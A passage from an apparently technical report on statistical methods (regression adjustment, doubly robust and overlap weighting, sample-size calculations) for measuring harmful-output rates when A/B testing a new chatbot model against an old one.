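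Estimating the slopes fixes this problem. Regressing outcomes on predictions separately in each arm gives what Arbour and colleagues call the calibrated estimate, which has a design effect of 1 − ρ². The table uses their formulas, with rescaled predictions and arms of equal size.

| Estimate | Bias | Design effect | At ρ = 0.3 | At ρ = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unadjusted | none | 1 | 1 | 1 |
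| Model-assisted (slope 1) | none | 2(1 − ρ) | 1.40 | 0.60 |
| Regression (fitted slopes) | very small | 1 − ρ² | 0.91 | 0.51 |
| Imputation, or "digital twin" | can be large | (1 − ρ)/2 | 0.35 | 0.15 |

Arbour and colleagues say regression has a "do no harm" property. If the predictions contain no information about harm, the fitted slopes are close to zero and the analyst gets roughly the unadjusted estimate. This property holds only in large samples, so with few harmful turns, fixing the slopes in advance is again safer. For the old model, the developer can estimate the slope from last month's traffic. The new model has no live history, so the developer would have to use the old model's slope, which may be somewhat wrong.

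A regression can also include both models' predictions for every unit. This helps if the old model's predictions contain information about the new model's failures that the new model's own predictions lack. Successive models from one company probably fail on many of the same prompts, so the extra gain may well be small.

For yes-or-no outcomes, *Calibeating Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) recalibrates the predictions with a logistic curve (Platt scaling). Platt scaling suits raw classifier scores, where a score of 0.3 might correspond to a real risk of 0.002. According to the paper, a standard software package for prediction-powered inference restricts the slope to a fixed range, which can make the estimate less precise than ordinary regression.

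The imputation estimate has the smallest design effect in the table, but this is because it uses a prediction for each user's outcome under the model they were not assigned. If the arms in the worked example are equal in size, the averages imply that the old model's predictions for arm B's prompts average 27 and the new model's predictions for arm A's prompts average 52. The estimate is then the average of 37 − 27 and 52 − 25, or 18.5.

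No term in this calculation cancels a constant error in the predictions. With a share *p* of units in arm B, the bias is

$$(1-p)\,[\bar q_{\text{all}}(B) - \bar Y(B)] - p\,[\bar q_{\text{all}}(A) - \bar Y(A)]$$

where *Ȳ*(B) and *Ȳ*(A) are the true rates if everyone had the new or the old model. Suppose these are 40 and 20, so that both sets of predictions are 10 too high. With equal arms the two errors happen to cancel. But if only 1% of users have the new model, as in a cautious early release, the bias is 9.8 on a true effect of 20. Nearly all of the "new model" data in that estimate would be predictions. In one of Arbour and colleagues' survey experiments, on organ donation, the imputation estimate was −0.28 and the unadjusted one was 0.04.

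### Centring on all units

Before running the regression they print, Arbour and colleagues subtract from each prediction the average for the unit's own arm. An analyst should not copy this step. It makes the average prediction in every arm exactly zero, so the fitted line in each arm passes through that arm's unadjusted mean at zero. The coefficient on the arm is therefore the plain difference in means, whatever the slopes.

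Their published results show this pattern. In the organ donation experiment, the estimate is 0.044 both without adjustment and with every version of the regression. In a second survey experiment, on green energy, it is always 0.247, and in a test of search ranking on a large online platform it is always 0.0380. Only the standard errors change. *CUPED*, a page in Datadog's documentation for its experiment software, points out that a real adjustment cannot produce this combination, because two estimates that always agree must have the same variance.

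The general formula that Arbour and colleagues give just before the regression does use the average over all units, as Lin did. Applied to the worked example, the possible choices give these effects:

| Average subtracted from each prediction | Effect with slope 1 | Effect with slope 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Own arm's average (33 or 48) | 12 | 12 |
| A single average of the predictions for whichever model each unit received (40.5) | −3 | 10.5 |
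| That model's average over all units in both arms (30 or 50) | 17 | 12.5 |

Only the method in the last row corrects for chance differences between the prompts assigned to each model without changing the predicted effect. It requires both models' predictions for every prompt, including the old model's predictions for prompts that the new model answered live.

The published standard errors are still informative, because the slopes and the scatter around the fitted lines are the same under own-arm centring as under the centring in the last row. The variance reductions that Arbour and colleagues report are therefore reasonable estimates of what a correctly centred regression would achieve, even though the adjustment did not change their point estimates.

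### The same method under another name

Researchers who evaluate recommendation systems from stored logs use what they call doubly robust estimation. It starts with a prediction of the effect and then corrects it with the errors that the predictions made on observed outcomes. For an A/B test it can be written as

$$\hat\Delta_{DR} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i \Big[\,q_i(B) - q_i(A) + w_i\,\big(Y_i - q_i(\text{model received})\big)\Big]$$

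where the weight *w* is 1/*p* in arm B and −1/(1 − *p*) in arm A. In the worked example, the predicted effect is 20, the average error is 37 − 48 = −11 in arm B and 25 − 33 = −8 in arm A, and the estimate is 20 − 11 + 8 = 17. This is the model-assisted estimate again.

The estimator is called doubly robust because its estimate is right in large samples if either the predictions or the assignment probabilities are right. A developer who runs an A/B test sets those probabilities, so the estimate is right in large samples even if the predictions are wrong.

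Jeunen (2026) proves in *Unifying On- and Off-Policy Variance Reduction Methods* that CUPED and its machine-learning successors are doubly robust estimates in which the prediction does not depend on which model answers. With a single prediction per prompt, the term *q*(B) − *q*(A) is zero and only the weighted errors remain. Jeunen leaves predictions that differ by arm to future work on online tests. With such predictions, *q*(B) − *q*(A) is no longer zero, and leaving it out produces the −3.

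Jeunen (2026), in *Accelerating A/B-Tests with Counterfactual Estimation*, changes the weights. When both systems would have produced the same output, the result adds noise but no information about the difference between them. The new weight depends on how likely each system was to produce the output that the user saw, and it is zero when the two were equally likely. Jeunen proves that this weighting never increases the variance, and names chatbots as a possible application.

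The gain for harmful outputs is probably small. If the model that wrote a 300-word reply was on average 5% more likely than the other model to choose each word, it was about two million times more likely to write the whole reply, so the new weight is almost identical to the ordinary one. The two models will sometimes produce identical text, such as a stock refusal, but those replies are harmless. When harm is rare, nearly all the variance comes from the few harmful replies, so giving less weight to refusals hardly reduces the variance.

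### What the choice of arm can change

All of these results assume that the arm cannot have affected the prompts. This holds for the first message a user sends after assignment, as long as the interface does not reveal which model will answer, but not for messages sent after the model has replied.

A user's second message responds to the model's first reply, and the model's earlier replies become part of the input to a classifier or a replay. A product with memory carries notes from one conversation into later ones, so even a new conversation can depend on earlier replies. The arm can also change which users return. People with risky requests may come back more often if the new model refuses less, or leave if it lectures them.

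Suppose both arms began with equally risky prompts, but the new model's replies in arm B led users to write riskier ones. Averaged over all turns, the harmful-output rate predicted for the old model is 36 per 100,000 on arm B's prompts and 30 on arm A's. An analyst who uses these predictions as an ordinary covariate with a slope of 1 subtracts 6 from the estimate. If the true effect is 20, the average estimate is 14. Applying the same classifier to every turn does not remove this bias, because the prompts differ between arms.

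Users adapt to a new model within minutes. In *Prompt Adaptation as a Dynamic Complement in Generative AI Systems*, Jahani, Manning and colleagues (2024) randomly assigned participants to the image generators DALL-E 2 or DALL-E 3 without telling them which one. Each participant had at least ten attempts to reproduce a target picture. Those with DALL-E 3 scored 0.0164 higher on similarity to the target picture and wrote prompts 24% longer. The researchers then replayed the DALL-E 2 users' prompts on DALL-E 3, which recovered 0.0084 of the gain, or 51%. Nearly all the rest came from changes in how people wrote their prompts.

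Adjusting that experiment for how well DALL-E 3 handles each prompt would have removed about half of the real effect. Adjusting for DALL-E 2's performance instead would have removed much less, because the improved prompts worked hardly any better on the older model. The size of the bias therefore depends on which model supplies the predictions, and a developer could not know it in advance. The study measured picture quality in a paid task, so the 51% can't be assumed to hold for harmful text. But it shows that replaying old prompts can miss a large share of a model's effect.

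Some data collected during a test may be safe to adjust for. Lin and Crespo (2024), in *Variance reduction combining pre-experiment and in-experiment data*, argue that the small interface changes tested at the online marketplace Etsy often don't affect behaviour such as the number of product pages viewed. They select such variables and adjust for them as though they had been measured before the test. A chatbot test, however, changes the model that writes every reply, so it is hard to think of a variable in the conversation that the change could not affect.

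Checking whether the arms differ on the variable is not enough. Suppose the running example has 100,000 graded turns per arm and well-calibrated predictions with a correlation of 0.3. The gap between the arms' average predictions then has a standard error of about 2.3 per 100,000. If the treatment shifted that gap by 3 per 100,000, a conventional significance test would miss the shift about three times in four, and the adjustment would still remove 15% of a true effect of 20 per 100,000.

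The software can also leak information about the outcome into the prediction. A classifier that reads the stored conversation may also read the live reply, in which case it is grading the outcome rather than predicting it. Arbour and colleagues advise generating predictions without access to the assigned arm or the outcome. If the developer trains the predictor on results from the test itself, they recommend cross-fitting, which means predicting each unit with a model trained on other units. They also warn against rewriting the predictor's instructions until the result looks good.

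### A valid score for each user

The developer randomises users, so the safest covariate is one number per user, fixed before the assigned arm could affect it. Randomising each turn separately, as the standard comparison in *Variance-Optimal Counterfactual Policy Design for Sample-Efficient Online A/B Testing* (2026) does for each interaction, would not solve the problem, because both models would reply in the same conversation and each one's replies would depend on the other's earlier ones. The test would then no longer estimate what happens if everyone has the new model.

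| Quantity | Can the arm affect it? | Valid covariate? |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted risk of prompts from the month before the test | No | Yes |
| Predicted risk of the first prompt after assignment | No, if the user cannot see which model will answer | Yes |
| Predicted risk of the second prompt in that conversation | Yes, through the first reply | No |
| Predicted risk of the first prompt a week later | Yes, through memory and who returns | No |
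| Number of turns during the test | Yes | No |

Pre-test history is the richer source. The developer can run a classifier on each user's prompts from the previous month, or replay both models on them, and add up the predicted chances of harm. The total is the number of harmful replies expected from a given model on that user's past prompts. For example, a user who sent 300 prompts, five with a 2% risk and the rest with almost none, gets a score of about 0.1.

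Because the harmful-output rate is a ratio, heavy users affect both parts of it. An analyst can deal with this by giving each user the value

$$V_i = R + \frac{H_i - R\,T_i}{\bar T}$$

where *H* is the user's number of harmful turns during the test, *T* the number of all turns, *R* the arm's overall rate and *T̄* the arm's average number of turns per user. The average of *V* within an arm is exactly *R*, so the ordinary regression formulas apply. The number of turns during the test appears here as part of the outcome, which is legitimate, and not as a covariate. The matching covariates are the expected harmful turns in the user's history and the number of turns in that history. Datadog's software follows the same logic for ratios, with one covariate for the top of the fraction and one for the bottom.

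Datadog measures each user's history over the 30 days before they enter the experiment. New users have none, and dropping them would change the population, so the software enters a zero and adds a second covariate that marks the value as missing. The missing history matters for a chatbot because new users may behave quite differently from regular ones, but their first prompt can supply some of the missing information.

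If the new model's name appears in a menu, curious users in arm B may make their first prompt a provocative question to test it. The developer would then have to hide the name or rely on history alone.

A user-level score of this kind will usually correlate less with harm than predictions made for every live turn, because what someone asked last month only roughly predicts what they ask today. Randomised experiments are needed to measure how much noise such scores remove in practice, and the rarity of harm limits the reduction further. But the bias from using a user-level score is negligible in large samples, which cannot be guaranteed with predictions made for every live turn.

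The developer could also count only the reply to each user's first prompt as the outcome. The adjustment could then make full, valid use of both models' predictions for each of those prompts. However, this changes the quantity being estimated, which would leave out any harm that develops after the first exchange.

### What a live test still adds to replay

If the developer can replay both models on every prompt and grade the answers, replay estimates the effect on a fixed set of prompts much more precisely than a live test does. In the running example, a live test with 100,000 turns in each arm has a standard error of about 7.7 per 100,000. Replaying each model once on all 200,000 prompts reduces that to about 5.5, because every prompt gets an answer from both models. Replaying each model twenty times reduces it to about 1.2.

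Even perfect predictions of each prompt's risk would not give the adjusted live estimate this precision. A prompt with a 5% risk usually gets a harmless reply and occasionally a harmful one, and no covariate can predict which. The live labels do provide a check on the replay. Williams and colleagues traced most of their largest forecasting errors to differences between their replay system and the real product. Such an error biases a pure replay estimate, but in an adjusted live test it only weakens the correlation between predictions and labels.

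Live tests also include users' reactions to the model. Williams and colleagues measured part of what replay misses by having GPT-5.4 continue conversations that people had begun with GPT-5.2, and comparing the results with conversations begun with GPT-5.4. They estimate that this difference in starting points would have caused an error of at most about 2.5-fold in any of their 20 categories. That is smaller than many of their other errors, but larger than the doubling in the running example. The estimate also includes changes in what people asked about from month to month, which an A/B test avoids.

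Long conversations are harder to judge. Williams and colleagues tried simulating several turns and found no meaningful improvement in preliminary work. Later turns may add little to the rates they measured, or their simulated conversations may not have developed as real ones do. A live test settles this if the developer counts harmful turns throughout each conversation.

Replay differs most from live use when the model uses tools. An AI agent that edits files or sends messages depends on the state of outside systems, and a developer cannot let an unreleased model act on those systems during a replay because it could cause the harm under study. Williams and colleagues had another model imitate the tools' responses for coding tasks. When the imitating model had the original session, a copy of the code, records of past tool calls and read-only network access, a separate model picked the imitation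 as the real session 49.5% of the time, compared with 11.6% without those resources. The original session is less useful when the new model acts very differently from the old one, and a new kind of harm may well begin in such cases.

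## Randomised experiments: how much noise adjustment has removed

In theory, a covariate removes a share of the variance equal to the square of its correlation with the outcome, but that correlation has to be estimated from data. In published experiments, the share removed has ranged from about 1% to more than 70%. The largest reductions come from consumer platforms that adjust for each user's past behaviour. Adjusting for AI predictions has so far removed much less.

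### Adjusting for past behaviour

Deng and colleagues reported in 2013 that adjusting for what users did before a test cut variance at Bing by 50%, which let Bing run a test with half the users or for half the time. The reduction implies a correlation of roughly 0.7 between users' behaviour before and during the test. It is a big help to a company that runs thousands of experiments a year and cares about differences of a fraction of a percent.

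A user's history usually contains more than one useful measurement. Meta's *Improving experiment precision with machine learning* (2021) describes MLRATE (machine learning regression-adjusted treatment effects), which uses many pre-test measurements. It trains a model with cross-fitting to predict each user's outcome, then uses the prediction as the covariate in an ordinary regression.

Meta measured the gain from MLRATE with A/A tests, in which both groups get the same product, so any difference between them is noise. Across 48 commonly tracked metrics, MLRATE's variance was on average over 70% lower than that of the unadjusted comparison, and about 19% lower than that of the usual adjustment for the metric's own pre-test value. If those averages combine simply, adjusting for the pre-test value alone removed roughly 60% of the variance, so most of the reduction came from the simplest covariate.

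Meta also says that an unadjusted test would need over five times as many users on average. Removing 70% of the variance from every metric would account for only 3.3 times as many, so the gains probably vary widely between metrics. If adjustment leaves 50% of the variance for one metric and 10% for another, the average remaining is 30%, but unadjusted tests would need 2 and 10 times as many users, an average of 6. A few very predictable metrics can raise the average in this way, so a developer should expect a smaller gain for a typical metric.

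The harmful-output rate is a ratio, with the number of turns in the denominator. The short-video platform ShareChat tested variance reduction on ratio metrics, which include click-through rates. The method improved confidence in 77% of cases, or kept the same confidence with 30% fewer data points, a design effect of about 0.7. Adding as many covariates as possible to the regression was counterproductive. A single prediction from gradient-boosted decision trees, a model that sums the outputs of many small trees, worked best. For safety data, this suggests combining a user's risk signals into one score before the test.

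### Adjusting for AI predictions

The covariate that Arbour and colleagues tested, a language model's prediction of what each person will do, is closer to an offline safety score. The table gives their main results. The correlations for the search test are derived from the variance reductions.

| Experiment | Outcome | Covariate | Correlation | Variance removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Organ donation survey, 600 people | Chose the target option | GPT-5.4's prediction | 0.13 | 2.1% |
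| Green energy survey, 600 people | Chose the target option | GPT-5.4's prediction | 0.37 | 13.7% |
| Marketing email, 42,613 customers | Visited the shop's site | GPT-5.4's prediction | 0.11 | 1.1% |
| Marketing email, 42,613 customers | Visited the shop's site | Ridge regression on eight customer facts | 0.17 | 2.9% |
| Search ranking, 5,000 users | Number of conversions | Language model's prediction | 0.11 | 1.3% |
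| Search ranking, 5,000 users | Number of conversions | Conversions before the test | 0.39 | 15.5% |
| Search ranking, 5,000 users | Number of conversions | Both | 0.40 | 16.4% |

Both surveys compared opt-in and opt-out wordings of a choice. GPT-5.4 estimated each participant's chance of choosing the target option from a profile of about 127,000 characters, based on the person's answers to 500 earlier questions. The predictions worked much better for green energy, where the earlier questions included scales that directly measure environmental attitudes.

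A much simpler model matched the language model's own predictions in one case and beat them in the other. Arbour and colleagues had GPT-5.4 pick ten relevant features from the survey, without seeing any outcomes, and used them in a ridge regression (a linear regression that shrinks its coefficients to avoid overfitting). The regression reached a correlation of 0.38 for green energy and 0.20 for organ donation.

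In both surveys, applying the full correction instead of a fitted slope raised the variance, by 36% for organ donation and 8% for green energy. This is consistent with theory, since the full correction can raise variance when predictions are weak.

In the email test, a retailer had randomly assigned 64,000 customers to a men's email, a women's email or no email. Arbour and colleagues compared the men's email group with the no-email group. The language model received only the same eight facts about each customer as the ridge regression, rewritten as text, and used them less effectively.

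The search test is the closest of the four to a model release. An online platform randomly assigned 13.2 million users to an old or a new ranking algorithm for a month. Arbour and colleagues then drew 2,500 users per arm from those who entered on the first day. Most users (70%) had no conversions. A language model predicted outcomes from each user's earlier activity, but adding its prediction removed less than one percentage point more noise than adjusting for past conversions alone. Adjusting for both reduced noise as much as adding about 20% more users (1,000 people) would have, and the full test had millions more users available. The adjustment lowered the p-value from 0.13 to 0.10, so the result stayed inconclusive.

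Adjustment has mostly produced moderate gains in trials outside the technology industry. Arbour and colleagues cite Schochet's review of eight large social science experiments, in which adjustment removed a median of about 25% of the variance, ranging from under 10% to over 50%. They also cite Shao and colleagues' comparison of 18 adjustment methods on 50 biomedical trials. The median reduction was 13% for continuous outcomes and 5% for binary ones, which are harder to predict. Machine learning did no better than simple linear regression.

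A harm label is binary, so 5% is probably a better guide than Bing's 50%. But AI predictions may be relatively more useful for harm than they were for search, where past conversions were already informative. The equivalent for harm is the number of harmful replies a user received last month. At 20 per 100,000 turns, someone who sends 300 messages a month receives 0.06 harmful replies on average, so nearly every user's count would be zero. A predicted risk score can still distinguish between these users.

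### Using the probabilities of each output

The methods so far adjust for differences between users. Recommender systems allow another approach, because the probability of showing each item to each user is known. Suppose the old algorithm shows a user a cookery video 10% of the time, and the new one would show it 30% of the time. An analyst who has only the old algorithm's logs can estimate the new one's performance by counting each of those views three times. This factor, the new probability divided by the old one, is called an importance weight.

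*A More Accurate Algorithm Comparison through A/B Testing using Offline Evaluation Methods* (Konishi, Ushiku and Saito, 2026) shows that reweighted logs can identify the better of two algorithms more reliably than a live test. In 10,000 simulated tests of two fairly similar algorithms, comparing the averages of the two arms picked the worse algorithm 27% of the time, while reweighting the data from arm A alone did so 9% of the time.

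This happens because the averages of the two arms come from different users, so their errors are independent, whereas both reweighted estimates come from the same users. If the sample happens to include unusually keen viewers, both estimates are too high, and much of the error cancels in the difference. Replaying two models on the same prompts has a similar advantage.

Importance weights cause trouble when the algorithms differ a lot. If the old algorithm shows a video once in 10,000 times and the new one shows it half the time, a single view counts 5,000 times. Konishi and colleagues avoid this by inserting an imaginary intermediate algorithm. They compare A with the intermediate algorithm on arm A's data, compare the intermediate algorithm with B on arm B's data, and add the two differences. They choose the intermediate algorithm's probabilities to minimise the main part of the variance,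 which gives each observed outcome the weight

$$w = \frac{\pi_B - \pi_A}{\pi_B + \pi_A}$$

where π is the probability that each algorithm would show what the user saw. The estimated effect is the weighted average outcome in arm A plus the weighted average outcome in arm B. The weight always lies between −1 and 1. For the cookery video it is 0.5, whichever arm showed it. For an item that both algorithms show equally often it is 0. If the algorithms never show the same item, the weights are 1 in arm B and −1 in arm A, and the result is the ordinary difference between the arms.

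Konishi and colleagues tested this in A/B tests simulated from viewing records of the video app Kuaishou. The records cover nearly every combination of 1,411 users and 3,327 videos, so the true performance of any algorithm is known. The ordinary comparison needed 350–400 observations to bring the rate of wrong choices down to 5%, while the new method needed 100–200.

Jeunen arrives at the same weights by treating the whole test as a single algorithm that mixes the old and new ones. With arms of equal size, the two estimates are identical except that Jeunen also subtracts a constant from every outcome to reduce noise further. Jeunen's version also allows unequal arms, and the best split can be far from even. In one simulation, the old algorithm made a single safe choice 95% of the time and the new one spread half of its choices over 100 options. Sending 81% of users to the new algorithm gave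 18% less variance than an even split, whereas a cautious early release would send most users to the old one.

*Variance-Optimal Counterfactual Policy Design for Sample-Efficient Online A/B Testing* changes the test itself by having a third algorithm choose what each user sees, then using weights to estimate the difference between the original two. The third algorithm favours items on which the original two differ and whose outcomes are hard to predict. In simulations with 25 to 75 possible items, this design needed 39–51% of the traffic to match an evenly split test that already used overlap weights. Its mean squared error was 81–88% lower than that of the plain difference between arms. The simulated effect was half a percentage point, and with 10,000 interactions even the best design detected it in fewer than 40% of runs.

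An output that is harmful half the time is much less predictable than one that is harmful once in 200 times. If the two models differ equally on both outputs, the third algorithm would therefore have the side effect of giving users the more dangerous one about seven times as often.

### When the output is a long text

When applied to a chatbot, all three methods require the probability of the whole reply under both models. That probability is the product of the probabilities of the reply's tokens (the words or word fragments that a model produces one at a time), so small differences between the models multiply across tokens.

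When the arms are equal in size and harm is rare, overlap weighting removes a share 1 − *w*² of a reply's contribution to the variance. The table shows how quickly that share shrinks in the earlier case, where the model that wrote a reply was on average 5% more likely than the other model to choose each word.

| Words in the reply | How many times likelier under its own model | Size of the overlap weight | Share of its variance removed |
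|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.05 | 0.02 | 99.9% |
| 10 | 1.6 | 0.24 | 94% |
| 50 | 11 | 0.84 | 30% |
| 100 | 130 | 0.98 | 3% |
| 300 | 2.3 million | 0.999999 | 0.0002% |

Plain offline reweighting does far worse than overlap weighting on long replies, because it weights each reply by the ratio of its probability under the new model to its probability under the old one. One 300-word reply in the old model's logs could count 2.3 million times. These methods look close to useless for ordinary chatbot replies, but they could still help with very short outputs, such as a one-word decision to block or allow a post.

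The probabilities are also difficult to compute. Jeunen warns that for generated text they can take a lot of computation or be numerically unstable. Adding logarithms instead of multiplying probabilities solves the simplest arithmetic problem, but both models still have to score every live reply. Many current models also write hidden reasoning before they answer. Many different chains of reasoning can lead to the same visible reply, and the reply's exact probability is a sum over all of them. The developer could count the reasoning as part of the output, but that makes the output longer and the overlap even smaller.

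Conversations make this worse because the situations in the two arms differ after the first reply. To cover a whole conversation, an analyst would have to treat all of the model's replies as one output, so ten replies of 300 words would become one output of 3,000 words.

Jeunen suggests that approximations based on embeddings may help. An embedding is a list of numbers that places similar texts close together, so the analyst could estimate how likely each model was to produce a given kind of reply, such as a refusal or a full answer. The weights would then have a usable size, but they could hide the effect the test is meant to measure. For example, two models might each answer a risky question half the time and refuse it otherwise, but the new model's answers might be harmful twice as often. Both models are equally likely to answer, so every answer gets a weight of zero, and the estimated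 effect is zero.

The designed test also has a problem with text. In its simulations, the third algorithm makes 5% of its choices uniformly at random, so that every item always has some chance of being chosen. That is easy with 75 items, but a uniformly random string of words is gibberish.

### Measuring the gain on safety data

None of these studies adjusts a harmful-output rate or uses a pre-release safety score as its covariate. Their outcomes are also far more common than harmful outputs. Arbour and colleagues describe conversions in the search test as sparse, yet 30% of users had at least one. In the running example, 0.04% of the new model's turns are harmful.

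A developer could measure the gain from adjustment for its own product before exposing anyone to the new model. It would grade a month of the old model's turns, compute each user's risk score from the month before, and correlate the two. Then, as in Meta's A/A design, it could split the same users at random a thousand times and compare the spread of the adjusted and unadjusted estimates.

The spread would also reveal mistakes that may not show up in a reported standard error, such as centring each prediction on its own arm's average.

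An A/A test of this kind covers only the old model's failures, and the new model may fail on different prompts. In the running example, the new model's harm rate is twice as high, so with arms of equal size it contributes two thirds of the variance. If a risk score removed 10% of the variance in the old model's arm and none in the new model's arm, the variance of the estimated difference would fall by only about 3%.

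## Calculation and simulation: rare harms and few events

An adjustment that removes 3% of the variance saves about 3% of the graded turns, so its value depends on how many turns the test needs. In the running example, where the harmful-output rate rises from 20 to 40 per 100,000, the test needs about 118,000 graded turns in each arm. Even a very good prediction of which prompts are risky may lower that number only slightly, because most risky prompts can still get harmless replies. When a test contains only a few harmful turns, adjusting for several covariates can more than double the false-alarm rate.

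### How many graded turns a test needs

A significance test at the 5% level wrongly reports a difference in about 5% of experiments where none exists. Its power is the probability of detecting a difference that does exist, and experimenters commonly aim for 80%. If the turns are independent and the true rates are *p_A* and *p_B*, the number of turns needed in each arm is about

$$n = (1.96+0.84)^2\;\frac{p_A(1-p_A)+p_B(1-p_B)}{(p_B-p_A)^2}$$

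The 1.96 comes from the 5% significance level and the 0.84 from 80% power. With rates of 0.0002 and 0.0004, the fraction is about 15,000, and multiplying it by 7.85 gives roughly 118,000.

| Old and new rate per 100,000 | Graded turns per arm | Expected harmful turns, old and new |
|---|---|---|
| 20 and 22 | 8.2 million | 1,650 and 1,810 |
| 20 and 30 | 392,000 | 78 and 118 |
| 20 and 40 | 118,000 | 24 and 47 |
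| 20 and 60 | 39,000 | 8 and 24 |

Detecting a doubling in a harm's rate takes about 24 harmful turns from the old model and 47 from the new one, however rare the harm is, but rarer harms take more traffic to produce that many. For self-harm, which Williams and colleagues measured at 3.7 per 100,000 turns for GPT-5.4, detecting a doubling would take about 636,000 graded turns per arm.

With only 10,000 turns per arm, the expected counts are about 2 harmful turns in one arm and 4 in the other. The standard error of the difference is then about 24 per 100,000 turns, larger than the true increase of 20. An exact test, which calculates probabilities directly instead of assuming a bell curve, would detect the doubling in fewer than 5% of such experiments.

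Grading more of the old model's turns helps only up to a point. Even if the developer knew the old model's rate exactly, it would still need about 78,000 turns from the new model, which has few users in a cautious release.

### Repeated turns from the same user

The formula assumes that every turn is independent, but someone who asks for one racist joke is likely to ask for another. Let *r* be the correlation between the harm labels on two turns from the same user. If the developer grades *m* turns from each user, the variance grows by a factor of

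$$1+(m-1)\,r$$

Suppose *r* is 0.02 in both arms. With ten graded turns from each user, the variance rises by 18% and the standard error goes from 24 to 27 per 100,000. If the 10,000 turns in each arm come from just 100 users, the variance triples and the standard error is 42.

The same problem arises in medical trials that randomise whole hospitals instead of patients. Zhu, Mitra and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging baseline covariates to analyze small cluster-randomized trials*, warn that ignoring the correlation between patients in the same hospital produces too many false positives. In a chatbot test, each user corresponds to a hospital. The developer can calculate the standard error from one value per user, such as *V* in the earlier formula for ratios. It can also grade one random turn from each user if it weights that turn by the user's total number of turns. Without the weights,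 light users would count as much as heavy ones, which would change the quantity being estimated.

### The ceiling on adjustment

Let *q* be the true chance that a model answers a given prompt harmfully, where the prompt includes any earlier conversation. A perfectly calibrated prediction that used everything in the prompt would equal *q*. If *p* is the overall harmful-output rate, the variance of a single turn's label splits into two parts:

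$$p(1-p) = \operatorname{Var}(q) + E[q(1-q)]$$

Adjustment can remove the variance that comes from differences between prompts, but not the variance that comes from chance in generating the reply, because no covariate recorded beforehand can predict it.

*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) splits the variance of capability benchmark scores in the same way. Its standard errors imply that differences between problems account for roughly half of the variance of a typical model's score on HumanEval, a set of 164 coding problems. Perfect predictions for each problem would therefore remove about half of the variance. For harmful-output rates, perfect predictions for each prompt would remove much less, unless the harmful turns come from prompts with a high *q*.

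A prompt with twice the risk appears twice as often among the harmful turns. The average of *q* over those turns, written *q̄*(harmful), is therefore *E*[*q*²]/*p*. Since Var(*q*) is *E*[*q*²] − *p*², the largest share of variance that adjustment can remove is

$$R^2_{\max} = \frac{\operatorname{Var}(q)}{p(1-p)} = \frac{\bar q(\text{harmful}) - p}{1-p} \approx \bar q(\text{harmful})$$

Because *p* is tiny, the ceiling is close to the average chance of harm that a perfect predictor would have assigned to the turns that proved harmful.

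In *Visualizing a marker's degrees of necessity and of sufficiency*, Gleiss (2025) gives an equivalent form, the average prediction among events minus the average among non-events. In Gleiss's data on 578 Covid-19 patients, a model that used only age predicted an average risk of death of 33% for those who died and 12% for those who survived, so age explained about 22% of the variance. For rare harms, the average among non-events is almost zero, so the explained variance is close to the average prediction among events.

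Suppose 1% of prompts produce 90% of the old model's harm, and a classifier identifies that 1% perfectly. The risky group has a harm rate of 0.9 × 0.0002 / 0.01, or 1.8%, which is 90 times the average. The classifier catches 90% of harmful turns and wrongly flags about 1% of harmless ones. That would be an excellent result for a safety filter, but adjusting for membership of the risky group removes only 1.6% of the variance.

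Out of 100,000 turns, about 1,000 are in the risky group, and a random split typically moves that number by about 32 either way. At a harm rate of 1.8%, 32 extra risky prompts add about 0.57 harmful turns. The total number of harmful turns averages 20 and typically varies by about 4.5. Squaring 0.57 and 4.5 gives variances of about 0.32 and 20, so chance differences in the number of risky prompts account for only about 1.6% of the variance in harmful turns. Nearly all the noise comes from which risky prompts happen to get a harmful reply.

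In Gleiss's terms, the flag's degree of necessity is 90%, because risk among unflagged prompts is 90% below the average. Its degree of sufficiency is only 1.8%, because a flag raises the risk from almost zero to 1.8% of the way to certainty. For a yes-or-no flag, the share of variance explained is exactly the product of the two, which is again 1.6%.

The ceiling rises quickly if the same harm comes from fewer prompts. In each row of the table, the risky group produces 90% of the harm and the overall rate is 20 per 100,000.

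| Share of prompts in the risky group | Harm rate in the group | Variance removed |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.18% | 0.14% |
| 1% | 1.8% | 1.6% |
| 0.1% | 18% | 16% |
| 0.02% | 90% | 81% |

If the new model doubles the risk of every prompt in the 1% example, the ceiling for its arm is 3.2%. Adjustment then removes between 2% and 3% of the variance of the difference between the arms. The developer would need roughly 3,000 fewer graded turns per arm, out of 118,000.

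In simulations by Arbour and colleagues, the share of variance removed depended on the predictability of the outcome multiplied by the quality of the prediction. Even the best possible AI predictions therefore gave only modest gains when the outcome was hard to predict. The median reduction of 5% for binary outcomes in biomedical trials fits this pattern, although most medical outcomes are far more common than harmful replies.

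Random grading errors further reduce the share of variance that adjustment can remove. If the grader wrongly flags one harmless turn in 1,000 at random, that share falls from 1.6% to about 0.3% in the 1% example, because the false alarms are unpredictable.

### When the ceiling is high or low

The ceiling is high if the prompts that produce harm do so nearly every time. For example, a model might have learned a false belief about a drug dose and repeat it whenever someone asks. The ceiling is low if harm depends mostly on the random sampling of the reply, as when a model produces a slur in twenty out of a million ordinary arguments about politics.

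There is evidence for both patterns. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) defines the "elicitation probability" of a query, the same quantity as *q*, and reports that much of the risk in deployment often comes from the queries where this probability is highest. The ceiling is an average over harmful turns, so a few near-certain failures can raise it a lot. If half of the harmful turns came from prompts with an 80% risk and half from prompts with a 0.1% risk, the ceiling would be about 40%.

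*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* reports contrary evidence. Repeated sampling produced harmful replies to many more queries than a single attempt did, even without a jailbreak (a prompt written to defeat the model's safety training), so the risk for many queries is low but not zero. If all live harm came from prompts that produce a harmful reply once in 10,000 attempts, the ceiling would be 0.01%.

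In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) measured how often chance changes whether a model refuses a harmful request or how fully it complies. Larsen sent each of 876 harmful requests 20 times to each of four open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters, varying the random seed and the temperature (a setting that controls how random the sampling is). A judge model labelled each reply as a refusal, partial help or full compliance. Depending on the model, 18–28% of requests received more than one label. When Larsen varied only the seed, 5–12% of requests changed label at temperature 0 and 13–24% at temperature 1.

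Stability also varied with the kind of harm. None of the 15 requests about self-harm fell below Larsen's threshold, while 89% of the 112 requests about copyrighted text did.

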